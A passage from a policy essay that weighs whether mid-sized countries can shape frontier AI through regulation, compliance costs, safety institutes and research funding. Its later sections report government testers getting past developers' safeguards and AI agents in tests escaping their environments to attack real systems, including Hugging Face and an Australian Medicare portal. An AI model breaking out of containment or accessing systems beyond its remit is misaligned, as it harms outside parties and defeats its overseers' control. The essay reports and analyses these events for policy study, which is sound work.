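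Okolo and Raji, unlike Leicht, want these countries to take a larger part in global governance. They recommend regional centres of expertise, money for travel and research, and leadership that rotates between countries. This would make the process fairer, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone power over a frontier developer. In 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members supported an African declaration on AI, which is impressive, but so far they have agreed only on wording.

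### Replies to Leicht

The history of the GDPR supports Leicht's argument less than he suggests. Companies lobbied hard against the law, and members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, which made data protection a popular cause and helped the law pass. Public attention can give politicians at home a reason to resist foreign opposition, even though it can also provoke that opposition.

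A crisis can also change what the great powers will accept. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, governments agreed on a treaty requiring countries to give early warning of accidents that might spread radiation across borders. The US and the Soviet Union both signed. The treaty required countries to share information rather than limit nuclear power, which made agreement easier, and an international agency with nuclear experts already existed to manage it. This suggests it could be worthwhile to prepare modest rules before an AI disaster, even if nobody powerful wants them yet. Leicht knows this argument but isn't persuaded, because he expects the US to insist on its own rules whatever happens.

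Resilience work can also bring a government back to dealing with AI developers. A government that wants to protect its hospitals from AI attacks needs to know what the latest models can do, and its experts will want to test them. Britain's cybersecurity clause would be an example if it ends up covering developers. Oladimeji, replying to Leicht's essay in an online discussion, argues that Nigerian officials who understand AI risks can protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations.

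Some demands about how companies build AI can also serve the national interest. Forethought proposes that middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the US or China disempower them. This would place a condition on the design of American AI, but a government could defend it to voters as ordinary self-protection. It is unclear whether the US would agree.

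Leicht thinks middle powers might again affect how others develop AI if they became strong enough by pursuing their own interests. The most ambitious route is a frontier developer owned by a coalition that would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that this would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for chips and data centres. He offers the figure as an educated guess and expects governments not to pay it.

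In a response called *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. That is a fair concern, because a country can have some influence on safety without its own frontier model. A good testing team costs far less than a frontier model, although it also achieves less.

### What 2026 did to the argument

Events since January have made Leicht's claim about American control look stronger. In June, a US order cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and Britain's testers also faced an interruption in September. But these events also cast doubt on his alternative, because a country can build a data centre in return for access to American models and still lose that access if Washington changes its policy. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he had expected at least another year to arrange such deals. He still prefers them, but says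 he would support the $500 billion project if the US blocked the deals and governments were willing to pay.

The July incidents with AI agents added to the attention that Leicht says makes foreign regulation harder, but they also strengthened calls for a British law. The autumn appeal led by Norway and Finland showed that other governments were becoming more willing to make demands. So far, there is little sign that those demands have changed how developers build or release models.

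The claim about reputation has probably weakened most. Calling AI safety a European import is less convincing now that the head of Anthropic, an American company, has used the G7 summit to ask for international cooperation on AI risks. Yet the US would lead the coalition he helped to propose. Mid-sized countries could still contribute testers and ideas, but Washington would strongly influence which of them developers had to take seriously.

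## Do rules in one market change how models are built elsewhere?

Leicht doubts that foreign rules can still change how American companies build AI, while supporters of the Brussels Effect think a large enough market can force a change. They disagree about what a company does when one of its markets imposes a rule the company dislikes. Laws in the EU and South Korea now provide some evidence. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only these two use a numerical threshold to identify the most powerful general-purpose models.

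### A developer's options

Suppose a government requires an outside safety test of every new model and makes the developer fix any problem the testers find. The developer could leave the market, build a separate version for it, submit the required documents without changing the model, or change the model for everyone.

Companies sometimes leave a market, at least in part. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its next Llama models, which could handle both images and text, from the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. A less drastic option is to launch in Europe a few months late.

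A company that only wants to make money will compare four costs:

- L, the profit it would lose by leaving
- S, the cost of building and running a separate version
- P, the cost of doing only the paperwork, which is the price of the documents plus the expected penalty (the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size)
- G, the net cost of changing the model everywhere, which is the cost of the work, plus sales lost elsewhere because the model arrives later or does less, minus any benefit elsewhere, such as customers who prefer a safer model

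The company changes the model everywhere when G is lower than each of the other three, or G < min(L, S, P).

In this invented example, a developer has worldwide revenue of $50 billion a year. The large bloc can fine it 3% of that, or $1.5 billion, and the mid-sized country can fine it $50 million. In either place, the documents cost $20 million, and a developer that does only the paperwork has a 30% chance of a fine.

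| Option (invented figures, $ million) | Large bloc | One mid-sized country |
|---|---|---|
| Leave (L) | 5,000 | 200 |
| Separate version (S) | 800 | 800 |
| Paperwork only (P) | 20 + 450 = 470 | 20 + 15 = 35 |
| Change the model everywhere (G) | 300 | 300 |
| **Cheapest choice** | **Change everywhere** | **Paperwork only** |

Raising the fine wouldn't help the mid-sized country much. A maximum fine of $1 billion would raise the expected cost of doing only the paperwork to $320 million, but the developer would then leave the market, which would cost it only $200 million. A country can't use penalties to make a profit-seeking company spend more than the country's market is worth to it.

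The country could overcome this limit by adopting a common rule with others. Two such countries would put $400 million of profit at stake, more than the change costs, although they would also need a large enough fine. Alternatively, the country could ask for a cheaper change. If changing the model everywhere cost only $30 million, the developer would do it even for this one country.

Italy's dispute with OpenAI in 2023 shows that a single country's regulator can change a company's practices when its demands are easy to meet. The Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later with an age check for Italian users and a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training. But these changes were to the service around the model, and the age check applied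 only in Italy.

The order in which governments act also matters. Once a developer has changed its model to comply with EU law, it can follow an identical rule in a smaller country at almost no extra cost. The smaller country's government would then see full compliance and might take credit for a change that EU law had caused.

The result for the large bloc depends heavily on how much a separate version costs. If the developer could satisfy the rule by spending $100 million on a filter for European accounts, it would do so, and users elsewhere would get the unchanged model.

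### Can companies split compliance by market?

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) uses Bradford's term "non-divisibility" for cases where making a separate European version of a product is too hard or too expensive. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views on whether this applies to AI.

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that rules in one market mostly don't change how AI models are built elsewhere. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and after paying for that, they had no good reason to keep a second, weaker system for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can use the same trained model everywhere and change only the documents that accompany it, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum. Keeping two sets of documents is cheap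 because the developer has already paid to train the model, which is the main expense.

M. V. Iradukunda had argued the opposite in an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety from an African perspective. Iradukunda argued that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself throughout, and that customising a model for each market would be so expensive that the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

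Each argument holds for some of the Code's measures. The Code's examples of ways to reduce a risk include removing dangerous material from the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. These change the model, and making a second version would be expensive. But the examples also include filtering what users type and what the model answers, and giving access to a few trusted users first. A company can do these things in one country and skip them in another, so Iradukunda's "throughout" is too strong.

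Security against theft is the clearest case of a measure that companies can't apply in only one market. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Protecting only the copies in Europe would be pointless if a thief could take the same file from a computer in Texas.

Christoph also makes an exception for frontier models, because rules on reducing risks might eventually require changes to the model itself. He adds that the EU could influence developers this way only if it spelled out the requirements early enough. So the two disagree less about technology than about how demanding the Code will be. It may not be very demanding, since it largely lets each developer set its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and a developer whose criteria match its current practice can comply everywhere without changing anything.

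Paperwork produced for EU regulators can also be useful in other countries. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) mainly proposes a standard summary of every safety evaluation. It would record which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and which dangers they looked for. A regulator in Japan or Australia could read the summary and decide whether to accept the result without repeating the test. If developers found one good report cheaper than five different ones, the EU's format could spread without any other country passing a law. Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI, because those trying to build an AI industry may prefer their own tests.

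Switzerland already relies on EU rules to some extent. It has almost no rules of its own for general-purpose models, and an expert who reviewed the findings of Schwab and colleagues attributed this to the reach of the EU's AI Act. Relying on the Act is a sensible way to save money if developers respond to it by changing their models everywhere, but if they change only their EU service, Swiss users may get less protection than their government expects.

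### What the EU requires

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would have regulated only uses of AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act*, ChatGPT's release led the European Parliament to propose separate duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final version that December.

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could do harm on a very large scale. Models above the Act's 10^25 threshold fall into this group unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception. Developers of these models must test them, including by deliberately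 trying to make them misbehave. The developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These extra duties still apply if the developer releases the model for anyone to download.

The Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific steps. Its safety chapter requires developers to write a safety framework and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. Developers must also publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports and use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* considers the public summaries a significant improvement, because several companies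 had published no safety framework at all and many left safety tests out of their reports.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's AI code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to work out its own way to comply, according to The Decoder. No large Chinese developer was on the list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that companies that didn't sign are still bound by the AI Act.

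The signatures are good evidence that European law can get commitments from most leading American developers, but weaker evidence that it changes their conduct, because a company could sign mainly to simplify compliance. Mia Hoffman, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechTarget that the EU's protections would also reach Americans, since companies would probably release the same models in both markets. Her reasoning applies to changes in the model itself, but American users wouldn't benefit from a report that a company sends only to Brussels.

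### What the EU has enforced

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, it can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the threat of losing access to the EU market could matter more than the fine.

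The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq says such requests are legally binding and that a company can be fined for false or misleading answers. If the answers aren't good enough, the Office can then evaluate the model.

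One set of requests dealt with safety, security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Some news reports give "more than 30" as the total for both sets, but according to Mondaq it refers to the copyright set. The number is therefore weak evidence of how closely the EU is checking frontier safety.

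Judging by the copyright requests, more than 30 companies hadn't published a summary a year after that duty began, although it is one of the cheapest in the Act to meet. Some may have had an excuse, because models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But the pattern also fits the cost comparison above, because companies could not be fined before August 2026 and so could save money by skipping even this paperwork. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reports that the requests also went to Chinese companies, which gives the EU at least some contact with developers that never signed the Code.

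In October 2026 the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks by their AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, they argue that it covers models on the market but not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing but would do so once a model escaped its test environment and affected the European market, and gave the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example.

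This dispute could matter more for other countries than anything in the Code. OpenAI doesn't run separate tests for Europe and Brazil, so if the Commission could require stronger barriers around those tests, everyone who might be attacked would benefit, including people in countries with no AI law. But if the lawyers are right, the EU has little power over a model at a stage when its developer may have switched off some safeguards to test it.

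The Commission might open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly. The Commission confirms only that it has sent requests and is studying the answers. Newsit also warns that an investigation could increase tension with the US, which is Leicht's main reason for expecting weak enforcement. A fine or an order to change how the companies run their tests would count against his view, while a decision to do nothing after finding a clear breach would support it.

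### South Korea: a law with a very small fine

Laws can also spread when other governments copy them. In 2022, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted that parts of the AI Act would probably change both companies' products and other countries' laws. The prediction about laws has not held up well so far. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the Washington policy institute CEPA, found echoes of the Act in Peru and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil, neither of which had become law by summer 2026.

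South Korea went further with its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect on 22 January 2026. Schwab and colleagues consider South Korea the only jurisdiction in their study, apart from the EU, to have independently passed binding rules that define these models, set a compute threshold, and impose duties to assess and evaluate them.

The Act's strictest duties apply to developers of models that are trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet other criteria for capability and risk. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it regulates AI in sensitive areas such as health care and lending.

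The threshold matches California's and one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, so South Korea more likely took the number from the US than from Europe. When the Act took effect, Korean officials acknowledged that no model anywhere met the conditions for the strictest duties, which matter most for frontier safety. Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used more than 10^26 operations, so either the officials doubted the estimate or the additional criteria excluded the model.

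The Act also requires large foreign companies without an office in South Korea to appoint a representative there. The rule applies to companies with more than 1 trillion won in annual revenue, more than 10 billion won in AI service sales, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day. Officials expected it to cover OpenAI and Google. The representative must answer the ministry's questions and submit the safety reports, and is within reach of Korean courts. This solves a practical problem many countries have with foreign developers, and it costs the developer very little.

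The penalties are unlikely to make developers do more than the paperwork. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a frontier developer that does only the paperwork, expected fines therefore add little to its costs. The government can order a company to correct a violation, but a company that ignores the order faces the same small fine.

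So far, the effects on foreign developers seem limited to representatives, notices and labels, and the grace period makes even these hard to interpret. Korean regulators have influenced foreign developers more through older laws. In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy regulator found that it had not fully followed Korean law. The app returned in April with a revised privacy policy. Like OpenAI in Italy, DeepSeek changed its service for one country, and there is no sign that it changed its model for others.

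### Australia: demands after the harm

A country can also wait to act until something goes wrong. In 2026 an OpenAI system breached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Australia opened an inquiry. Australia has no binding law aimed at developers of general-purpose models, so the case is a useful test of what a mid-sized country can demand without one.

After an incident, a government can start by having investigators ask the developer for specific records, such as what the system did, when the developer noticed and whom it told. Handing these over is a small burden compared with retraining a model, and refusing would look bad to other customers. The government can also ask the developer to delete any data the system took, compensate victims and promise to change how it runs its tests.

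Ordinary laws can support some of these demands. Australia's Privacy Act covers foreign companies that do business in the country, and courts can impose penalties of A$50 million or more for serious breaches. A privacy regulator doesn't need to establish how much compute went into a model or whether the company had put it on the market, so it avoids the problem the EU now faces over models in testing. Criminal law is less useful because computer crimes usually require someone to have intended the unauthorised access. If no employee told the system to enter the portal, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

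As in the EU's case, a better-contained test environment would protect every country, so Australia might bring about a worldwide change by asking for something that benefits Australians. But it could not claim much credit if OpenAI would have made the same change anyway. OpenAI was also dealing with the attack on Hugging Face and questions from Brussels, and any company would want to keep its systems from attacking outsiders. Australia's influence would be easier to see if the inquiry led to a commitment that OpenAI had not already made elsewhere, such as notifying the Australian government within a fixed time whenever a test affects an Australian system.

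Waiting for harm before acting also has a limit. Investigating a breached portal can prevent another breach, but if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, an investigation comes too late to stop the release.

### Could American state laws explain the same changes?

California's Senate Bill 53 requires many of the same measures as the EU's Code. It took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after the EU's duties began and seven months before the Commission could enforce them. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, which takes effect in 2027, and Illinois followed. An American company might respond more readily to laws where it has its offices, investors and largest market than to EU rules.

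The New York and Illinois laws can't easily explain the earliest changes. Companies signed the EU's Code in July and August 2025, before any of the three state laws existed. New York's legislature had passed its bill that June, so developers may have expected the law, but an American bill would not have given them a reason to sign a European code. The signatures can reasonably be counted as an effect of EU law.

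For what companies did afterwards, the causes are much harder to separate.

| Practice | Before these laws | EU law and Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Anthropic and OpenAI from 2023, Google from 2024 | Required, with a public summary | Large developers must publish one |
| Outside evaluation | Some, by agreement | Required, with exceptions | Developer must disclose how far outsiders took part |
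| Reporting serious incidents to a government | No general duty | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations | No legal threshold | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Outside the law |

The first row is the strongest evidence against large claims about either law's influence. Three leading developers had written safety frameworks before either the Code or the California law existed, so neither law started the practice. The laws may have made it harder to abandon these frameworks, and may have pushed slower companies to write their own.

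Incident reporting is different because few companies would choose to report incidents to a government by a deadline. Yet the EU and California introduced similar duties within months of each other, so a company that built one reporting system for both could have been responding to either. The two also share some gaps. For example, neither requires developers to report near misses, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite.

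European influence should be easiest to see where California requires less. If a developer starts paying for independent tests of every major model, it is more likely to be responding to EU law, because California would only require it to disclose whether it had done so. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations, most of them probably below California's threshold. If companies start publishing full safety reports for models between the two thresholds, EU law is a better explanation than California's, although some companies may use one procedure for everything they release.

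### How far the influence reaches

On the five-step scale, the EU has clearly reached step 3, where companies make a commitment. It has probably reached step 4 for documents and reporting, though California and the companies' own earlier practices also contributed. The change that would matter most for safety is if a developer retrained a model, or delayed its release everywhere, because of a European rule. Nobody has yet publicly shown that this has happened. Confidential reports to the AI Office might contain such a case, so the lack of a public example is only moderate evidence that none exists.

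Countries acting alone have also reached step 4, but with smaller demands. Italy and South Korea got companies to change their services for local users. South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires local representatives and notices to users, but its strictest duties have had almost no chance to work. No mid-sized country acting alone has been shown to have changed a frontier model for the rest of the world, as the cost comparison would lead us to expect for any expensive change.

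The best evidence would be a dated record of a European evaluation that found a fault, followed by a fix in the version that Americans use. The AI Office could publish such a record without revealing dangerous details. Researchers could also test the same model from accounts in Paris, Toronto and Chicago. If it refuses dangerous requests equally well in all three cities, the developer is not splitting its safeguards by market. If only the Paris account is safer, Christoph's argument applies to safeguards as well as documents. The comparison would need to cover models from before and after August 2026, because identical behaviour across the cities could mean that European law had changed nothing.

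## Do research clusters and safety institutes buy influence?

Testing whether a model behaves the same way in Paris, Toronto and Chicago takes expertise. Governments pay for this expertise by funding university researchers and hiring testers into AI safety institutes. These researchers and testers can't fine developers, so they can influence how companies build AI only by persuading others to act on what they find.

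### How a safety institute works

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest test case because it is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit. The companies it tests therefore helped persuade the government to create it, so their early cooperation is weaker evidence that the institute changed their minds.

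An institute needs technical staff who could earn more in industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite lower salaries. An institute also needs developers to agree to share their models, preferably before release. According to research that Schwab and colleagues cite, independent evaluators with similar voluntary arrangements complain that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to test a model.

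The testers look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the model's safeguards. They may also measure "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. For some tests they use a version with the safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to answer could still have the dangerous knowledge.

Afterwards, the institute reports its findings to the developer and publishes some of them. Canada's safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold details that would help attackers, such as working methods for bypassing safeguards. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice and a French paper on testing with limited resources. The French institute recommends asking, before any test, which decision the test will inform and what result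 would change that decision.

Most institutes must rely on others to act on their findings. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only the EU's AI Office can act on its own findings. AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model or fix one, and it cannot stop a release. It doesn't seem to want such powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements on frontier developers and hopes that the practices it works out with them will later inform formal standards.

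### What changed after the tests

The best evidence that government testing changes products comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described fixes they had made after testers from the British and American institutes got past their safeguards. Anthropic said one discovery had led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for that single trick would not have stopped similar ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has now found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

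This is influence at step 4, where companies change their practice, and it probably protected users far outside Britain. But American testers share the credit, and the companies chose which fixes to describe. Those fixes mostly changed the protections around a model, which costs much less than retraining it. The 2026 tests that received the most attention have a weaker record of changing what developers do.

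In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended computer network. It concluded that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier one, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Anthropic itself decided not to release the model generally and gave it only to selected users, including AISI. An earlier private result might have contributed to that decision, but there is no public sign that it did.

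The British government responded on 15 April, when two ministers wrote to business leaders that AI models could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise (full text in Kendall and Jarvis 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Wiggin notes that the letter cites AISI's finding, which documents the link between the test and the warning. The ministers asked British companies to defend themselves but made no request of Anthropic.

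AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the well-protected network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and must gain administrator control of the research computers. Unlike in the April test, the designers did not plant a route for the model to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run.

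The network had automated defences but no human defenders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also ran without their developers' usual safeguards. But AISI thinks larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results, and calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The test is good evidence of a large jump in ability between models, but it is a poor guide to how often a real attack would succeed.

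AISI published the result on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so publication could not have delayed that model. The immediate response again came from the British government. Its National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments and fix weaknesses within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An official at the centre acknowledged that none of the advice was new. It is too early to say whether OpenAI will change anything because of the test. The model's safeguards were off, so the test did not show whether they work.

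In a third case, AISI changed its own practices after AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened, and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It was able to resume most of the work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI published the changes in the hope that others doing similar work would find them useful. If a developer copied them, that would be influence at step 4, but an unusual form of it, because AISI learned the lesson by making the same sort of mistake itself.

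AISI's tests therefore have a clearer effect on the British government than on developers. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office published a letter the institute had sent him, and he said the same day that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI. The five-step scale measures what people outside the country do, so it doesn't count advice to British ministers and businesses. That advice could still protect British hospitals, and Leicht wants middle powers to concentrate on that kind of protection.

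It is also getting harder to keep the tests useful. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. A smaller country that pays for one good test could find it outdated before its next budget.

### Access that Washington can interrupt

AISI has little control over its main source of influence, early access to new models. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's testers. An American official said the government wanted to test the models and secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Earlier that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some leading models and had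 tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing the Telegraph, reports that the White House changed its mind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. Britain technically reached step 5, because it got the US to change a policy, but the change only restored the access Britain had a month earlier. It is also unclear whether AISI's skill persuaded the US or whether the US simply wanted to do an ally a favour.

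A larger shift in American policy came the same week. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). British officials had also been discussing incident reporting, but the American government had little need for a foreign institute to alert it to the problem, because American companies' AI agents had just attacked real systems.

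### Other countries copy the institute

AISI has been much more successful at getting other governments to copy it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, several of which had British help. The US announced its own institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit, so later governments were following an American example as well as a British one.

AISI's free testing software, Inspect, is more specific evidence. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. Software influences its users because it comes with choices about how to set up a test and record the answers. Testers in different countries can also compare results more easily if they use the same tool. This influence didn't require a treaty, and it would probably continue if AISI lost access to new models.

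In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network's founding statement describes its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and minimise harm (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

The members soon began testing together. According to AISI, the British and American institutes jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In the network's first wider exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers used Meta's Llama 3.1, and later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. These were mainly trials of testing methods. Anyone could already download Llama 3.1, so the results could not have stopped its release.

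In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice. The guide covers how independent evaluators should choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities, and report results so that others can compare them. Because it builds on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, mid-sized countries seem to be refining an American approach as much as exporting their own. Common methods would matter more if a law or a large customer required developers to pass tests based on them.

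By then the word "safety" had disappeared from several names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government said the institute would focus on serious threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The US renamed its institute that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Canada's institute has since taken a similar name, according to Schwab and colleagues.

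The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's new name to a long-term focus on the science of testing, and links that work to public trust, adoption and economic growth. The name describes what the institutes do, but the order of events also fits a simpler explanation, that members wanted to keep the Trump administration in the group and avoided a word it disliked. If so, mid-sized countries gave up some of the language to keep the joint work going. That may have been a good trade, because testers can check whether AI models help with biological weapons whatever the network is called. But it weakens the claim that these countries are spreading a safety norm, since the wording here moved towards Washington's preferences.

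Norway shows how a country without its own frontier model testers can benefit from another country's institute. On 12 November 2026 ministers signed the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers topics from computing power to defence. The UK's AISI and AI Norway, which mainly helps businesses adopt AI, will share good practice on testing and what they know about the abilities and risks of advanced models. The statement creates no legal obligations, and the cooperation depends on available resources. Norway might learn about a dangerous model through AISI without negotiating access itself, provided AISI's agreements with developers allow AISI to share the information.

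### From Canadian grants to an international report

Research funding influences norms more slowly than a testing body does, and its effects are harder to trace. The most promising link is from Canadian public funding, through Yoshua Bengio, to the International AI Safety Report.

Canada's support for Bengio's work is well documented, but most of the work that made him famous came before the 2017 national strategy. In 2004, CIFAR began funding a small group around Geoffrey Hinton that included Bengio, when few other funders took neural networks seriously. Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The strategy helped Bengio build Mila into a large institute and gave him good reasons to stay in Montréal. This plausibly added to his influence, but he would probably have been a leading figure without it.

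The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned the report, and Britain chose Bengio to chair it. His scientific reputation and his willingness to speak publicly about catastrophic risks were both obvious qualifications, but Canadian grants did not make him willing to speak out. AISI has provided the report's secretariat, so Britain has funded it more directly than Canada has.

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The experts who wrote the report had full control of its content. Britain, China, India and the EU were among its backers, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026), a blog post criticising the American decision not to join them.

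The US backed the report's first edition and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to sign the final version. Its reasons are unclear, since it was also withdrawing from other international agreements at the time. The decision was largely symbolic, because the experts did not need American support to publish the report. It still makes establishing a norm harder. A shared account of the evidence is most useful in a dispute when both sides have already accepted it, and American officials can now more easily treat this one as other countries' opinion.

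Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so American support would not have turned it into a set of rules. The lack of recommendations probably helped China and India to support the report. It also means that the report on its own reaches only step 1, where governments share a description of the problem. Evidence of further influence would be a regulator or developer that adopted a particular rule because of the report.

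Bengio's work on the EU's Code of Practice is a shorter route from expertise to a norm. He chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce serious risks, and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report, was one of its vice-chairs. Most leading American developers then signed the Code's safety chapter, so a researcher whom Canada had supported for decades had helped write commitments that companies accepted, which is step 3. Canada supplied some of the expertise, but the companies signed because of EU law. Canada also had little control over how Bengio used his expertise, because a grant that makes scientists independent leaves them free to disagree with the government that funds them.

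| Link from Canadian funding to a safety norm | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Canada funded Bengio and Mila | Documented |
| The funding made him internationally influential | Plausible, mainly for money spent before 2017 |
| His reputation made him chair of the international report | Plausible, along with his public warnings about AI |
| He helped write the EU's Code, which companies signed | Documented |
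| The wording he worked on changed how a company builds models | Not shown |

### Singapore gets both sides to write together

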